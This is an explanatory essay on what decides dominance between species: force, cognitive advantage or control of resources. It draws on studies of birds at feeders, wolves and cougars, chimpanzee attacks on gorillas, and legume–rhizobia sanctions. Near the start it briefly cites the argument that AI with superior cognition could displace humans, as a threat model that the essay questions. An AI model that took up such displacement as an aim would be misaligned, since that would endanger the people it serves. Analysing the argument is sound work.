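# Whether power or intelligence decides which species dominates another

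## What it means for one species to dominate another

One species dominates another when it regularly gets its way at the other's expense or sets the conditions under which the other lives. Ecologists study dominance among wolves, pumas, ants and many other animals that compete for food and space. Human dominance is the most far-reaching. People have cleared more than 40 percent of the planet's habitable land for farming, and about a quarter of large mammal species now face extinction.

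People keep tigers in cages, but there is no agreed explanation of why they can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, humans control tigers because humans are smarter. The biologist Roland Ennos, in Literary Hub's *How the feeble human biped came to dominate the natural world* (2026), credits physical power, because people armed with sticks and stones hit harder, throw farther and cut deeper than any other animal. In *Why humans run the world* (2015), the historian Yuval Noah Harari credits cooperation in large numbers. He would bet on a chimpanzee to outlast him if the two were alone on an island, but on 1,000 people against 1,000 chimpanzees, because only humans cooperate flexibly with strangers. Control of food is another possible explanation, since a caged tiger eats only what its keeper brings. The answer also matters outside biology.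 AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument that if superior cognition put humans on top, AI with better cognition would displace them.

### Three senses of dominance

The most exact definition comes from the study of animal behaviour. Carlos Drews, who reviewed the field's competing usages in 1993, defined dominance as a pattern in repeated aggressive encounters between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance in this sense is a relationship between two animals, so no animal is dominant by itself, and a single victory does not establish it. The definition does not specify why the winner wins, and it may be larger, better armed, cleverer or just bolder.

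Contest dominance is the same pattern between species. One species regularly wins its encounters with another, which comes to yield without a fight. Ennos describes a clear example from a BBC film. Three Dorobo men in Kenya stalked to within fifty yards of fifteen lions feeding on a wildebeest, then stood up and marched at them shoulder to shoulder. The lions scattered without a fight. One man cut off a haunch while the other two stood guard, and they left before the lions had decided what to do. Ennos attributes the lions' retreat to a long history of people killing lions with sticks, spears and arrows.

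Dominance is a looser idea between species than between individuals. In *Are pumas subordinate carnivores, and does it matter?*, Elbroch and Kusler (2018) counted publications for each pair of species and classed a species as dominant if more publications supported its dominance than the other's. They classed wolves as dominant over pumas based on 18 of 23 sources. The other five recorded pumas killing wolves, so "wolves dominate pumas" describes what usually happens. They also counted indirect effects, such as a puma changing its diet where wolves are present. Drews's definition would exclude these effects because the two animals need never meet.

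Those indirect effects belong to a second sense, ecological dominance, in which a species shapes the habitat, numbers and survival of many others, whether or not it ever encounters them. The philosopher Hugh Desmond gives the most extreme example in *Dominion*. About two billion years ago, cyanobacteria, microbes that live off sunlight, became so numerous that their waste product, oxygen, caused a mass extinction and forced the survivors to adapt. Ecological dominance therefore does not require intelligence, since cyanobacteria achieved it without winning fights or planning anything.

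The third sense is control over another species' movement and breeding. Desmond notes that over millennia people turned the Eurasian wolf into many varieties of dog suited to human purposes, while dogs do not try to control how humans reproduce. An animal can be controlled in this sense without obeying people in daily life, as many cats are. Such control can also exist without contest dominance. A zookeeper decides where a tiger sleeps and which tiger it mates with, but stays out of the enclosure because the tiger would win an unarmed fight. The tiger therefore has contest dominance over the unarmed keeper, but it has almost no effect on human numbers or habitat.

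Ants give some measured evidence of the same split. Nelson and Mooney (2025), in *Different Aspects of Dominance Are Not Equivalent When Testing for Trade‐Offs*, set out tubes of diluted honey in 16 mountain meadows in Colorado and recorded which of five groups of ants displaced which. They then estimated how common each group was from pitfall traps. Success at the honey and abundance in the traps ran in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.96. The big, aggressive ants tended to be scarce and slow to find food. With five groups the result is fragile, and the differences in success at the honey were not themselves statistically significant. In one-on-one fights in vials, where the groups clearly did differ, the correlation was −0.86 and just missed significance. (Nelson and Mooney use "ecological dominance" for something narrower, a group's share of the food relative to its abundance.)

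### Force, resources and cognition

The rival explanations of why the tiger is caged reduce to three possible causes. Force is the ability to injure, kill or physically displace another party, through size, weapons or numbers. Control of resources is the ability to grant or withhold something the other party needs. Cognitive advantage is being better at learning, planning, modelling others or sharing knowledge, and it has to be measured separately from success in getting one's way.

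Most real cases involve both force and intelligence. A thrown spear is force, but someone first had to work out how to make one and teach others. A thousand people acting together also have force, but Harari attributes their cooperation to shared stories about gods, laws and money, which is a cognitive explanation. The disagreement over "weapons" and "brains" is therefore partly about how far back to trace the causes. Ennos focuses on a late cause, the energy that muscles and tools deliver, while the Future of Life Institute focuses on an earlier one, intelligence.

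The two views still imply different outcomes in real cases. If force decides encounters, a clever species without force should lose, and a species of modest intelligence with enough force should win. If intelligence decides them, the clever species should usually find a way around its weakness.

### The circularity problem

Testing whether power or intelligence decides dominance requires a definition of intelligence that does not already settle the question, and the best-known definition comes close to settling it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions and drew on what they share to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this definition among those closest to a consensus. The definition names no mental faculty. Legg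 and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and memory, and allow that capacities humans lack could produce the same effect.

Under that definition, the claim that the more intelligent party dominates means that a party better at achieving its goals almost everywhere will achieve them against a party that is worse at it. Very little could count against this claim, because if the tiger had caged the keeper, that would simply have been evidence that the tiger was more intelligent. The Future of Life Institute runs into this difficulty on a single page, which calls superintelligent AI "by definition very good at attaining its goals" and also explains human control of tigers by human intelligence. If "smarter" means the same thing in both places, the explanation is that humans get their way with tigers because humans are good at getting their way. The writer Dwarkesh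 Patel makes a similar complaint, using human examples including Stalin, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026).

Legg and Hutter noticed a version of the problem in tests of animal intelligence. Psychologists can check a child's test score against later school results, but it is unclear what an animal's score should be checked against. They remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the standard were survival or number of offspring.

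Their mathematical version is less circular than the slogan. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward. The agent is a rule that takes everything perceived so far and produces the next action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight. One of their environments is a guessing game. Two coins land, and a player who has correctly guessed the number of heads keeps them. With fair coins the best rule is always to guess one. A more intelligent agent keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

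In this set-up, every agent has the same moves available, and claws and rifles are not part of π. A tiger and a keeper would have to choose from the same moves, and it would be an open question whether the one with the higher score would also win fights in the forest. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure computes K. In ordinary argument, people fall back on the informal definition and judge intelligence by success in the world, where claws and rifles matter a great deal.

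A testable claim therefore needs a measure of cognition that does not involve an opponent. One such measure is whether an animal can open a latched puzzle box to get food. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) reports that Benson-Amram and colleagues compared problem solving in 39 carnivore species and found that species with larger brains for their body size did better. *Big Cat Coalitions* describes a similar test in which lions outperformed leopards and tigers. Performance in such tests seems to reflect abilities used in the wild, at least in songbirds. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) found that species that solved more problems in captivity also had more recorded inventions of new foraging techniques, but it found no such link with trying new foods.

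Brain anatomy is a second, rougher measure of cognitive ability. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that the absolute number of neurons in the cerebral cortex largely determines a species' cognitive ability. Inferring ability from anatomy is much less reliable than watching an animal solve a problem, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* still calls the link between brain size and cognitive ability highly controversial.

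Behavioural tests also have problems. Legg and Hutter point out that people design them around human senses, whereas rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell. Researchers also cannot tell an animal what the task is, so it may fail only because it did not understand what they wanted. These measures can support a claim that one species is much better than another at some kind of problem, but they are too crude to rank species of similar ability. A theory of dominance that depended on such a ranking would be hard to support.

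### Three kinds of power

"Power" is as ambiguous as "intelligence". In *Three Notions of "Power"*, John Wentworth distinguishes three kinds and illustrates each with a person.

Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought, so his authority did not get him good terms. Kevin Systrom had bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade. He co-founded Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars, so he presumably became rich while having hardly anyone to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox during a smallpox outbreak in 1774, because he knew that this milder disease protected milkmaids. He got what he wanted, which was to protect his family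 from smallpox, while Louis XV of France, with all his wealth and authority, died of it the same year.

Wentworth's definition of dominance is close to Drews's. It is based on the consistent order in which animals back down. If Bob yields to Alice and Carol yields to Bob, then Carol will usually yield to Alice. One commenter on the essay objected that dominance is the ability to make credible threats, and that backing down is only its outward sign. The objection has some merit for dominance between species. The lions' retreat from three Dorobo men makes little sense unless the men posed a threat, and that threat came from force.

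Bargaining power in Wentworth's full sense hardly exists between species, because it requires many traders and something that works like money, which a cow cannot save. Species can, however, have leverage, which is simpler. One species has leverage over another when it can influence the other by holding something the other wants and cannot take by force. Leverage requires no prices or contract, and the side that has it need not be the stronger or more intelligent one.

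Getting what one wants is the sense of dominance that matters most for humans, but it is nearly what Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence measures, which brings back the problem of circularity. Jesty's story suggests a way to separate power from intelligence. His advantage was a particular piece of knowledge, which someone could have discovered before the outbreak by asking him about milkmaids, while his power was the outcome. Wentworth adds that this kind of power has no single scale, since being able to prevent smallpox does not make someone able to reverse ageing. The same is presumably true of species, since people can drain a marsh and drive out everything that lives there but have not got rid of rats.

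### Separating the causes

People usually argue for the power of intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, objects that this is a sample of one. Humans differ from chimpanzees in weapons, numbers, food supply and accumulated knowledge, so the comparison cannot show which difference made humans dominant. The post suggests looking at other pairs of species. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but they do not control the leopards, which sometimes kill them.

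A useful test case is one in which a single candidate cause varies while the others stay roughly equal, or in which the causes would lead to opposite outcomes. Ennos, writing for another purpose, describes an example of the first kind from Roman arenas. Lions killed condemned prisoners, who were unarmed, but specialist gladiators killed lions with swords, spears and bows. Both groups had human brains, and the result reversed with the weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the gladiators also had knowledge from their training. For control of resources, a similar test would compare a stray dog that can feed itself at a rubbish heap with an equally strong and clever dog that eats only from a particular person's hand. Any difference in that person's control over the two dogs must come from the food.

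Many comparisons fail this standard. Lions do better than leopards on the puzzle box, but they are also heavier and live in groups, so a lion driving a leopard off a carcass supports every theory equally. Other pairs have too little to do with each other. AI Impacts notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths without having dominated them in any clear sense, but elephants and moths seldom want the same thing. A useful case needs some conflict of interest, or at least something one species could gain from the other.

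Even a clean comparison of this kind shows only what decided the encounter. Fights in the arena show that swords mattered, but not how one species came to have them. To answer that, the comparison has to follow a single species, whose brain stayed roughly the same, from before it had the weapon to after.

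## Force and the outcome of fights between wild species

Wild animals fight with their own bodies and whatever companions are nearby, so their contests show how much size, natural weapons and numbers affect the outcome when neither side has made weapons such as spears. Researchers have also recorded tens of thousands of these contests, between hundreds of pairs of species, whereas the human rise happened only once.

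### Why the weaker animal usually leaves

Most of these contests end before either animal gets badly hurt. In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker explained why with the idea of resource-holding potential, an animal's ability to win an all-out fight over something like a carcass or a nest hole. Size, strength, weapons and physical condition add to it. Parker argued that animals should assess each other before fighting, and that the one with less potential should usually withdraw, since it would probably lose and might get injured.

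Suppose a carcass is worth V to an animal, an injury does it harm equal to C on the same scale, and only the loser of a fight is injured. An animal that wins with probability p gains pV − (1 − p)C on average by fighting and nothing by leaving, so it does better to fight only if p is above C/(V + C). If V is 4 and C is 10, the animal needs a better than 71 percent chance of winning. With an 80 percent chance it gains 1.2 on average, while its opponent, with a 20 percent chance, loses 7.2. The opponent does best to leave at once, which is the yielding by default in Drews's definition of dominance. But if the weaker animal is starving and the carcass is worth 50 to it, it gains 2 on average by fighting, even though it will lose four times out of five.

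The problem is harder for evenly matched animals, because neither should fight an opponent that is certain to fight back, but if both leave, neither gets the carcass. The Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, models this case. Hawk and dove are two ways of behaving, and both can occur within one species. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured. A dove only threatens, and leaves if the other animal attacks. When two doves meet, each gets half the prize on average.

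| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | (V − C)/2 | V |
| A dove gets | 0 | V/2 |

If the prize is worth V = 4 and an injury subtracts C = 10, two hawks average −3 each, a hawk gets 4 from a dove, and two doves get 2 each. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −3h + 4(1 − h), or 4 − 7h, and a dove averages 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4, so hawks do better and spread when they make up less than 40 percent of the population, and doves do better above that share. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, but if V is greater than C, every animal should be a hawk. At the 40 percent mix, every animal averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if all were doves. An all-dove population cannot last, though, because a hawk that appeared in it would get 4 from every encounter.

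With the same payoffs, a simple animal can beat a calculating one in a single encounter, because being good at predicting an opponent can be a disadvantage. Suppose one animal always works out the best reply to its opponent, and the other attacks no matter what. Fighting back gives the calculating animal −3 and leaving gives it 0, so it leaves, and the attacker takes the whole prize. The attacker wins because it is committed to attacking and its opponent can tell. The advantage disappears if the opponent cannot tell, and two committed attackers that meet will both do badly. A calculating animal that expected to meet the same rival again might also fight now to earn a reputation for it.

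### Size and weapons in birds

Birds supply most of the data on real contests between species because they fight over food where people can see them. In *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species*, Martin, Freshwater and Ghalambor (2017) compiled 26,212 contests between 270 pairs of species, each pair from a single family. In 80 percent of the pairs, one species won at least 80 percent of the contests, and in almost half it won every one. Of the 28 pairs with records from more than one site, 26 had the same winner at every site. Dominance between species is therefore stable, at least among related birds. In the lopsided pairs, the larger species was dominant 87 percent of the time, and the winners averaged 57 percent heavier than the losers.

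Size matters less when the opponents are distantly related. *When David Beats Goliath* (Martin and Ghalambor, 2014) compiled 23,362 contests between 246 pairs of bird species. The birds were vultures at carcasses, hummingbirds at nectar, and antbirds and woodcreepers catching the small animals that flee from army ants. The study counted only contests with a clear winner and left out birds defending their nests and fights with several birds on both sides. The larger species won most of its contests in 201 of the 246 pairs. The smaller species won most of its contests in only 2 of 27 pairs from the same genus, but in 18 of 62 pairs from different families.

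Two species in the same genus have much the same build, so the heavier one has more muscle behind the same weapons. More distantly related species differ in other ways too. Martin and Ghalambor suggest that smaller species won because of traits such as strong legs and talons, quick acceleration in flight and new ways of fighting. Some of the larger species that lost had bodies suited to other tasks. Woodcreepers, for example, climb tree trunks well but compete badly away from them. In the study's statistical model, extra weight has less effect on how lopsided the results are as genetic distance increases, and the effect falls to about zero for the most distantly related pairs in the data. Weight is therefore a good guide to fights between similar animals but a poor one when their bodies differ a lot. Most of the traits that make up for lower weight are also physical, though. Only new ways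 of fighting might involve much cognition, which the study did not measure.

Garden feeders attract a wider mix of species, and *Fighting over food unites the birds of North America* (Miller, Bonter and colleagues, 2017) ranked 136 of them by dominance. Volunteers reported 7,653 cases in which one bird drove off another of a different species (Haigh, 2018, *When 136 Bird Species Show Up at a Feeder, Which One Wins?*). A computer program turned the reports into one score per species, much as a league can rank teams that have not all played each other. Body weight largely predicted the ranking. The wild turkey came top with 66.93 and the Eurasian tree sparrow last with −24.46. The common raven, known for solving problems, scored 38.19, well below the much heavier turkey.

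Woodpeckers ranked higher than their weight would suggest, which Haigh attributes to their heavy bills and strong claws. The downy woodpecker narrowly outranks the larger eastern bluebird. Warblers also ranked higher than expected, while doves ranked lower than their weight predicted. Miller attributes the warblers' rank to temperament, calling them "pugnacious little things" that are often high in testosterone and used to defending winter territories. Of the birds at the feeder, warblers may be the closest to the committed attacker in the Hawk-Dove game.

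The ranking also contains a few circles. House finches dominate purple finches, purple finches dominate dark-eyed juncos, and juncos dominate house finches. Such circles could not occur if the species with more of a single quality, such as weight or intelligence, always won. But they are rare, so one quality or a fixed mix of several could still account for most of the order.

Leighton, Lamour and colleagues (2022), in *Both morphological and behavioral traits predict interspecific social dominance in birds*, looked for traits other than weight that explain a species' rank. Among species of similar weight, those with longer bills ranked higher, which fits an explanation based on force, since a bill can be a weapon. Species tended to rank lower if a larger share of their fights were between members of the same species.

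A bird's success against other species can also depend on whether members of its own species are present. Berberi, Miller and Dakin (2023), in *The effect of sociality on competitive interactions among birds*, analysed over 55,000 displacements among 68 species and compared them with how many of each species usually visit a feeder together. A single bird from a solitary species was more likely to displace an opponent of its own size than a single bird from a social species. Social species did better when others of their species were present. Pine siskins lose most encounters when alone, but Living Bird's *Who Wins at the Bird Feeder* (2024) reports that they become twice as successful in a group of five. Northern cardinals, which tend to be solitary, do worse in groups, possibly because they are watching each other.

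Dakin had expected the more social species to be stronger for their size, according to Audubon's *In Bird Feeder Battles, Social Species are Featherweights*. The result also counts slightly against the idea that social life makes animals clever and that cleverness wins fights, because social birds should then have done well on their own. However, the number of siskins at a feeder is a poor measure of their intelligence.

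When cognition does affect contests at the feeder, it seems to help the loser. Living Bird describes a later study by Leighton in which species that usually live side by side fought less than expected, while species that seldom meet fought more. Leighton's explanation is that birds that see each other regularly are more likely to know which of them would lose, and the likely loser saves energy by leaving. Such learning would reduce fighting without changing which species is dominant.

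### Numbers among carnivores and apes

Conflicts between wolves and cougars (also called pumas) come close to testing the effect of numbers with body size held constant. For *Diets, dominance hierarchies, and kleptoparasitism drive asymmetrical interactions between wolves and cougars*, Binder, Ruprecht and colleagues (2026) tracked both species in northern Yellowstone for nine years with GPS collars. The two species are similar in size, and male cougars are typically the largest animals of either. Cougars are also much more efficient hunters, catching prey in over 80 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for Yellowstone's wolves. But the wolves live in packs that average ten animals, while cougars live alone.

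The packs had a clear advantage. Wolves killed two of the twelve adult cougars that died during the study. In both cases they found the cougar at an elk carcass with no suitable tree nearby, killed it without eating it, and took the elk. Cougars killed none of the 90 wolves that died. Of 79 encounters between collared animals, 33 took place at a cougar's kill and only one at a wolf's, where the cougar soon left. Wolves were drawn to cougar kills more strongly when the cougar was still there, so they were not just scavenging abandoned carcasses.

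The result can reverse when the wolves have no pack. Cougars killed two wolves outside the park, in 2000 and 2003, after the wolves had left their packs, and Binder and colleagues mention further cases elsewhere involving lone wolves or pairs. A lone wolf has the same brain and teeth as a wolf in a pack, so the obvious explanation for the difference is its lack of companions. Such cases may also account for some of the sources in Elbroch and Kusler's count in which pumas killed wolves.

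Although wolves have contest dominance over cougars, their return has not noticeably reduced the number of cougars in northern Yellowstone. Cougars keep to rugged ground and forest, where they can escape. They also eat more deer, which rose from 15 percent of their diet in 1998–2005 to 42 percent in 2016–2024, probably because elk had become scarcer. A deer is smaller than an elk and takes less time to eat, so wolves have less time to find it. Collared wolves turned up at 13.5 percent of the elk that cougars killed within the wolves' range, but at only 7 percent of the deer.

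Weight and numbers can also favor opposite sides. Lions are much heavier than spotted hyenas, but each species steals from the other, and Binder and colleagues report that both body size and group size decide who gets the carcass. Darnell, Graf and colleagues (2014), in *Space Use of African Wild Dogs in Relation to Other Large Carnivores*, tracked wild dogs, which are smaller than lions and hyenas, in a South African park. The dogs avoided lions, especially while they had pups in a den, but did not avoid hyenas. The suggested reason, that the packs were big enough to defend their kills against hyenas, is plausible, but the study did not compare large packs with small ones. The dogs may also have avoided only lions because lions regularly injure and kill them, while hyenas mostly steal their food.

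Lions win most fights with other African carnivores, but this does not always keep rivals away. For *The functional effects of African lions on co-occurring carnivores*, Everatt, Andresen and colleagues (2026) searched for tracks in northern Kruger National Park. They estimated that hyenas used 37 percent of the sites with lions and 36 percent of those without. Leopards and cheetahs were more common where there were lions, perhaps because they all go where the prey is.

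Numbers also explain how chimpanzees have beaten gorillas, even though an adult male gorilla, or silverback, weighs roughly three times as much as a male chimpanzee. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two attacks in 2019 in Loango National Park, Gabon. In the first, 27 chimpanzees met about five gorillas. The silverback charged and knocked a young female chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him, jumped on him and hit him until he retreated with the rest of his group. The chimpanzees seized an infant gorilla, which died, and three chimpanzees were injured. In the second attack, 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas. The silverback fled early, the chimpanzees chased the females through the trees, and another infant died.

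The same chimpanzee community had met gorillas nine times between 2014 and 2018, always peacefully, and twice the two species had fed in the same trees. The chimpanzees' intelligence did not increase in 2019, so it cannot explain why they began attacking gorillas that year. Southern and colleagues point out that both attacks came in months when fruit was scarce and the two species were eating much the same food. Both also happened before or after patrols, in which chimpanzees travel to the edge of their territory looking for neighbours. The evidence is limited to these two attacks, and neither killed an adult gorilla. The silverback in the second may have fled partly because he was not used to the human observers, as the chimpanzees were.

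### Whether the species with the bigger brain wins

No published study appears to test whether brain size predicts which species wins contests once body weight is taken into account, so there seems to be no direct evidence on whether smarter wild species win more fights for their size. The bird studies cover weight, bills, relatedness and flock size, but not brains. Someone could run the test with existing data, since Miller and colleagues scored 136 species and brain weights are available for almost 2,000 kinds of bird.

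The closest test concerns food theft. In *Foraging innovations and kleptoparasitism in birds*, Morand-Ferron (2007) collected 856 field reports of birds taking food from another species and tested whether brain size or body size explained the thefts. Families with larger brains for their body size were more likely to include thieves, as were families that hunt vertebrates. Body size was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included these two factors. At the species level, thieves had relatively larger brains than their victims (p = 0.035) but were not significantly heavier (p = 0.71).

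This suggests that an animal can use cognition to get food that it could not win by strength. Adult black-headed gulls rob lapwings more successfully than young gulls of about the same size and speed, which improve as they learn to time their attacks. Some birds appear to give false alarm calls and steal food while the rest of the flock looks out for a predator. But stealing differs from dominating, because a thief that snatches a worm and flies off has not taught its victim to yield. The reports also cover only successful thefts, so how often clever birds tried and failed is unknown. The comparison between thieves and victims treats each thief species as independent evidence, although related species tend to have similar brains.

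Predators and prey show a similar pattern. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* summarises an analysis by the ecologist Michio Kondoh of 623 pairs of fish species in which one eats the other. The prey had relatively larger brains than the predators, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the more intelligent species always dominated. A larger brain may still help prey survive. *Predation impacts brain allometry and offspring production in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for large or small brains and exposed them to predators in semi-natural conditions. The large-brained females survived longer, but the large-brained males did not. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between species, because the guppies belonged to one species and the researchers had bred them to differ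 in brain size. However, escaping a predator more often does not give a guppy power over it.

The leopards that sometimes kill chimpanzees fit this pattern. Many of them weigh about as much as an adult chimpanzee and have a far smaller brain, but they have claws, long canines and the advantage of surprise. Intelligence probably still improves a primate's chances. A study reported by Live Science looked at predators in Africa and South America, including leopards and chimpanzees, and compared how common each prey species was with how often it was eaten. The predators ate small-brained prey more often than expected from its numbers, and ate primates least. Primates also climb well and many live in groups, which may partly explain the result.

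### Whether a coalition is force or cognition

One could argue that the chimpanzees at Loango won through intelligence, because they cooperated and cooperating takes intelligence. Southern and colleagues attribute the chimpanzees' advantage over the larger gorillas to their ability to cooperate. They also discuss the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which biologists developed to explain why chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities. According to this hypothesis, chimpanzees attack when relations are hostile and they outnumber the other side by enough to attack at little risk to themselves. An animal that behaves like this has to judge the odds in some way, and one that judges them better should make fewer dangerous mistakes.

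Numbers are force, though, since ten wolves can injure a cougar that one wolf could not. Many animals with much smaller brains than chimpanzees also gather in groups, including wolves, hyenas and wild dogs. Siskins gain from having other siskins nearby even if these take no part in the dispute. A pack has to share its food, which Binder and colleagues note pays off mainly for animals that hunt prey too large for one of them to kill. How many companions an animal has at a carcass therefore depends a great deal on what its species eats, and low intelligence is not the reason cougars live alone.

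A coalition's victory can be credited to cognition only if there is evidence that the coalition did something a less intelligent group of the same size and strength could not have done. The Loango attacks do not provide that evidence, because nine chimpanzees hitting a silverback from all sides are dangerous even without a plan. Hyenas can likewise kill much larger lions when enough of them attack together. Cognition might matter more in deciding when to attack or in bringing a larger group together, but in the wild cases the effect of these skills cannot be separated from the effect of numbers.

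Chimpanzees hunt small prey even though they have large brains and form coalitions. According to *Prey preferences of the chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, they prefer animals of 7.6 kilograms or less and avoid adult baboons, which are too big to catch safely, though they take young ones. Human hunter-gatherers, who have weapons, kill animals up to 2.76 times the weight of an adult woman.

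## Control of resources and dependence between species

One species can also influence another by controlling something the other needs, such as food, shelter or a service. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed that, among people, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A waterhole two days' walk away, for example, does little to reduce B's dependence on A for a nearby one.

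Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. He treats power as a property of a relationship rather than a person, so "A is powerful" means little unless we say over whom. The same person may dominate one partner and give way to another.

Emerson used the example of two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmate. He gave no exact formula, so suppose a child's dependence is the value of an afternoon with the other child minus the value of the next best afternoon. Playing together is worth 10 to each and playing alone is worth 2, so each child's dependence on the other is 8. Then a third child, C, moves nearby and makes friends with A but not B. An afternoon with C is worth 9 to A, so A's dependence on B drops to 1, while B's dependence on A stays at 8.

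| | A's dependence on B | B's dependence on A | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have only each other | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A also plays with C | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| B also plays with C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Emerson predicts that after C arrives, A will slowly come to dominate B, though A has not become stronger or cleverer, and even if none of the children understands what is happening. B can restore the balance by making friends with C, as in the last row, or by losing interest in playing with others. B can also make A keener on B's company, for instance by admiring A, or join up with C so that A has to deal with both of them or neither.

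Researchers can test the rule by first measuring or changing an animal's alternatives, and then checking whether it gets a worse deal when it has fewer. The rule would be circular if the only evidence of B's dependence were that B gives way.

### Leverage and biological markets

Emerson's idea of dependence is broad enough to include force, since a weak animal depends on a strong one not to bite it. In 2002 the primatologist Rebecca Lewis treated force separately. *Mating First, Mating More*, a study of wild primates, summarises her distinction as one between power from dominance, which relies on force, and power from leverage, which works where force cannot. A strong monkey can snatch fruit from a weak one, but it would have trouble forcing the weak one to groom it carefully.

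Cougars gain little from being better hunters than wolves because a wolf pack that wants a cougar's elk can take the carcass. The cougar can't withhold the elk to get something in return.

An animal that holds something others cannot seize may be able to trade it. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed the theory of biological markets in the 1990s to explain the terms of such trades. *Game theory in biology* describes a biological market as one in which several partners of one kind make offers and partners of another kind choose among them. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) point out in *Biological trade and markets* that no court enforces trades in nature, so a trade lasts only if each side does better by keeping it up than by cheating. A partner's chance to leave for a better one discourages cheating, and competition among those who offer the same thing can reduce what they get for it.

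Two field experiments changed the alternatives directly, though each involved only one species. In one, which Hammerstein and Noë describe, researchers enabled a low-ranking female vervet monkey to provide food for her group, and other monkeys groomed her in return. This benefit fell significantly when a second female could also provide food. The first female's rank and abilities had not changed, but the other monkeys now had another source of food. In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, Grinsted and Field (2017) studied wasps that forage for a dominant breeder in exchange for a place in her group. They freed up nesting spots and supplied extra nesting partners across whole subpopulations. The subordinate wasps then foraged less, presumably because a dominant wasp that demanded too much could now lose her helpers.

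### Soybeans and their bacteria

Plants and bacteria have no brains, so cognition cannot explain which of them benefits more. Peas, soybeans and other legumes house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small root lumps called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds and oxygen. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce, so a strain that took the plant's food without fixing nitrogen should spread unless the plant treats it differently.

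In soybean experiments that Hammerstein and Noë cite, researchers kept normally cooperative rhizobia from fixing more than about 1 percent of the usual amount of nitrogen. They did this by replacing the air around the roots with argon and oxygen containing only traces of nitrogen. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. The treated and untreated bacteria belonged to the same strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results.

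At all three scales, the bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen were less numerous, and their reproductive success fell by about half. In the single nodules, oxygen levels dropped within two days and the nodules let less oxygen in, so the plant was probably restricting the supply. A shortage of nitrogen probably didn't limit the bacteria themselves, because the researchers estimated that fixing nitrogen at even 1 percent of the normal rate would have let them quadruple in ten days.

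Biologists call this response a sanction, although the plant does not intend to punish the bacteria. The outcome fits Emerson's rule because the bacteria in a nodule depend on a single soybean plant, which has many other nodules and can do without theirs.

A stricter test keeps the bacteria the same and changes the plant's alternatives. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave pea plants two strains at a time, one of which fixed nitrogen at about 30 percent of the normal rate. When the other strain fixed none, the mediocre strain's nodules held many bacteroids, the swollen cells that fix nitrogen. When the other strain was fully effective, the mediocre strain's nodules held significantly fewer bacteroids, and its remaining bacteria were smaller. The mediocre strain was genetically the same in both cases apart from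 a fluorescent tag, but in the second case the plant had a better source of nitrogen.

Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) found in *Measured sanctions* that legumes detect differences in how much their rhizobia cooperate and punish the less cooperative ones more severely.

The plant's control is fairly crude, though. Peas cannot distinguish a fixing strain from a non-fixing one before the nodule forms, according to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*. Two strains sometimes share a nodule, and Underwood and colleagues found that the plants then cut back the whole nodule, harming the fixing strain along with the non-fixing one. Sanctions may not always work, either. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* mentions several reports, some on soybeans, in which bacteria with mutations that stopped fixation did not necessarily reproduce less in the nodule.

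### Acacias and their ants

Bullhorn acacias in Central America house ants in hollow thorns and feed them nectar from glands away from the flowers. The ants attack animals that try to eat the tree. Most ants get energy from sucrose, the main sugar in plant sap, which they break down with an enzyme called invertase. The acacia's nectar contains almost no sucrose, and its adult worker ants cannot digest sucrose, although they could as larvae.

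In *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014), Martin Heil and his colleagues found that chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar, quickly blocked invertase, the enzyme in the ants' guts that digests sucrose. It did so even in gut liquid with the cells removed. A newly emerged worker that drinks nectar as her first meal therefore loses the ability to digest sucrose and has to keep feeding on the tree.

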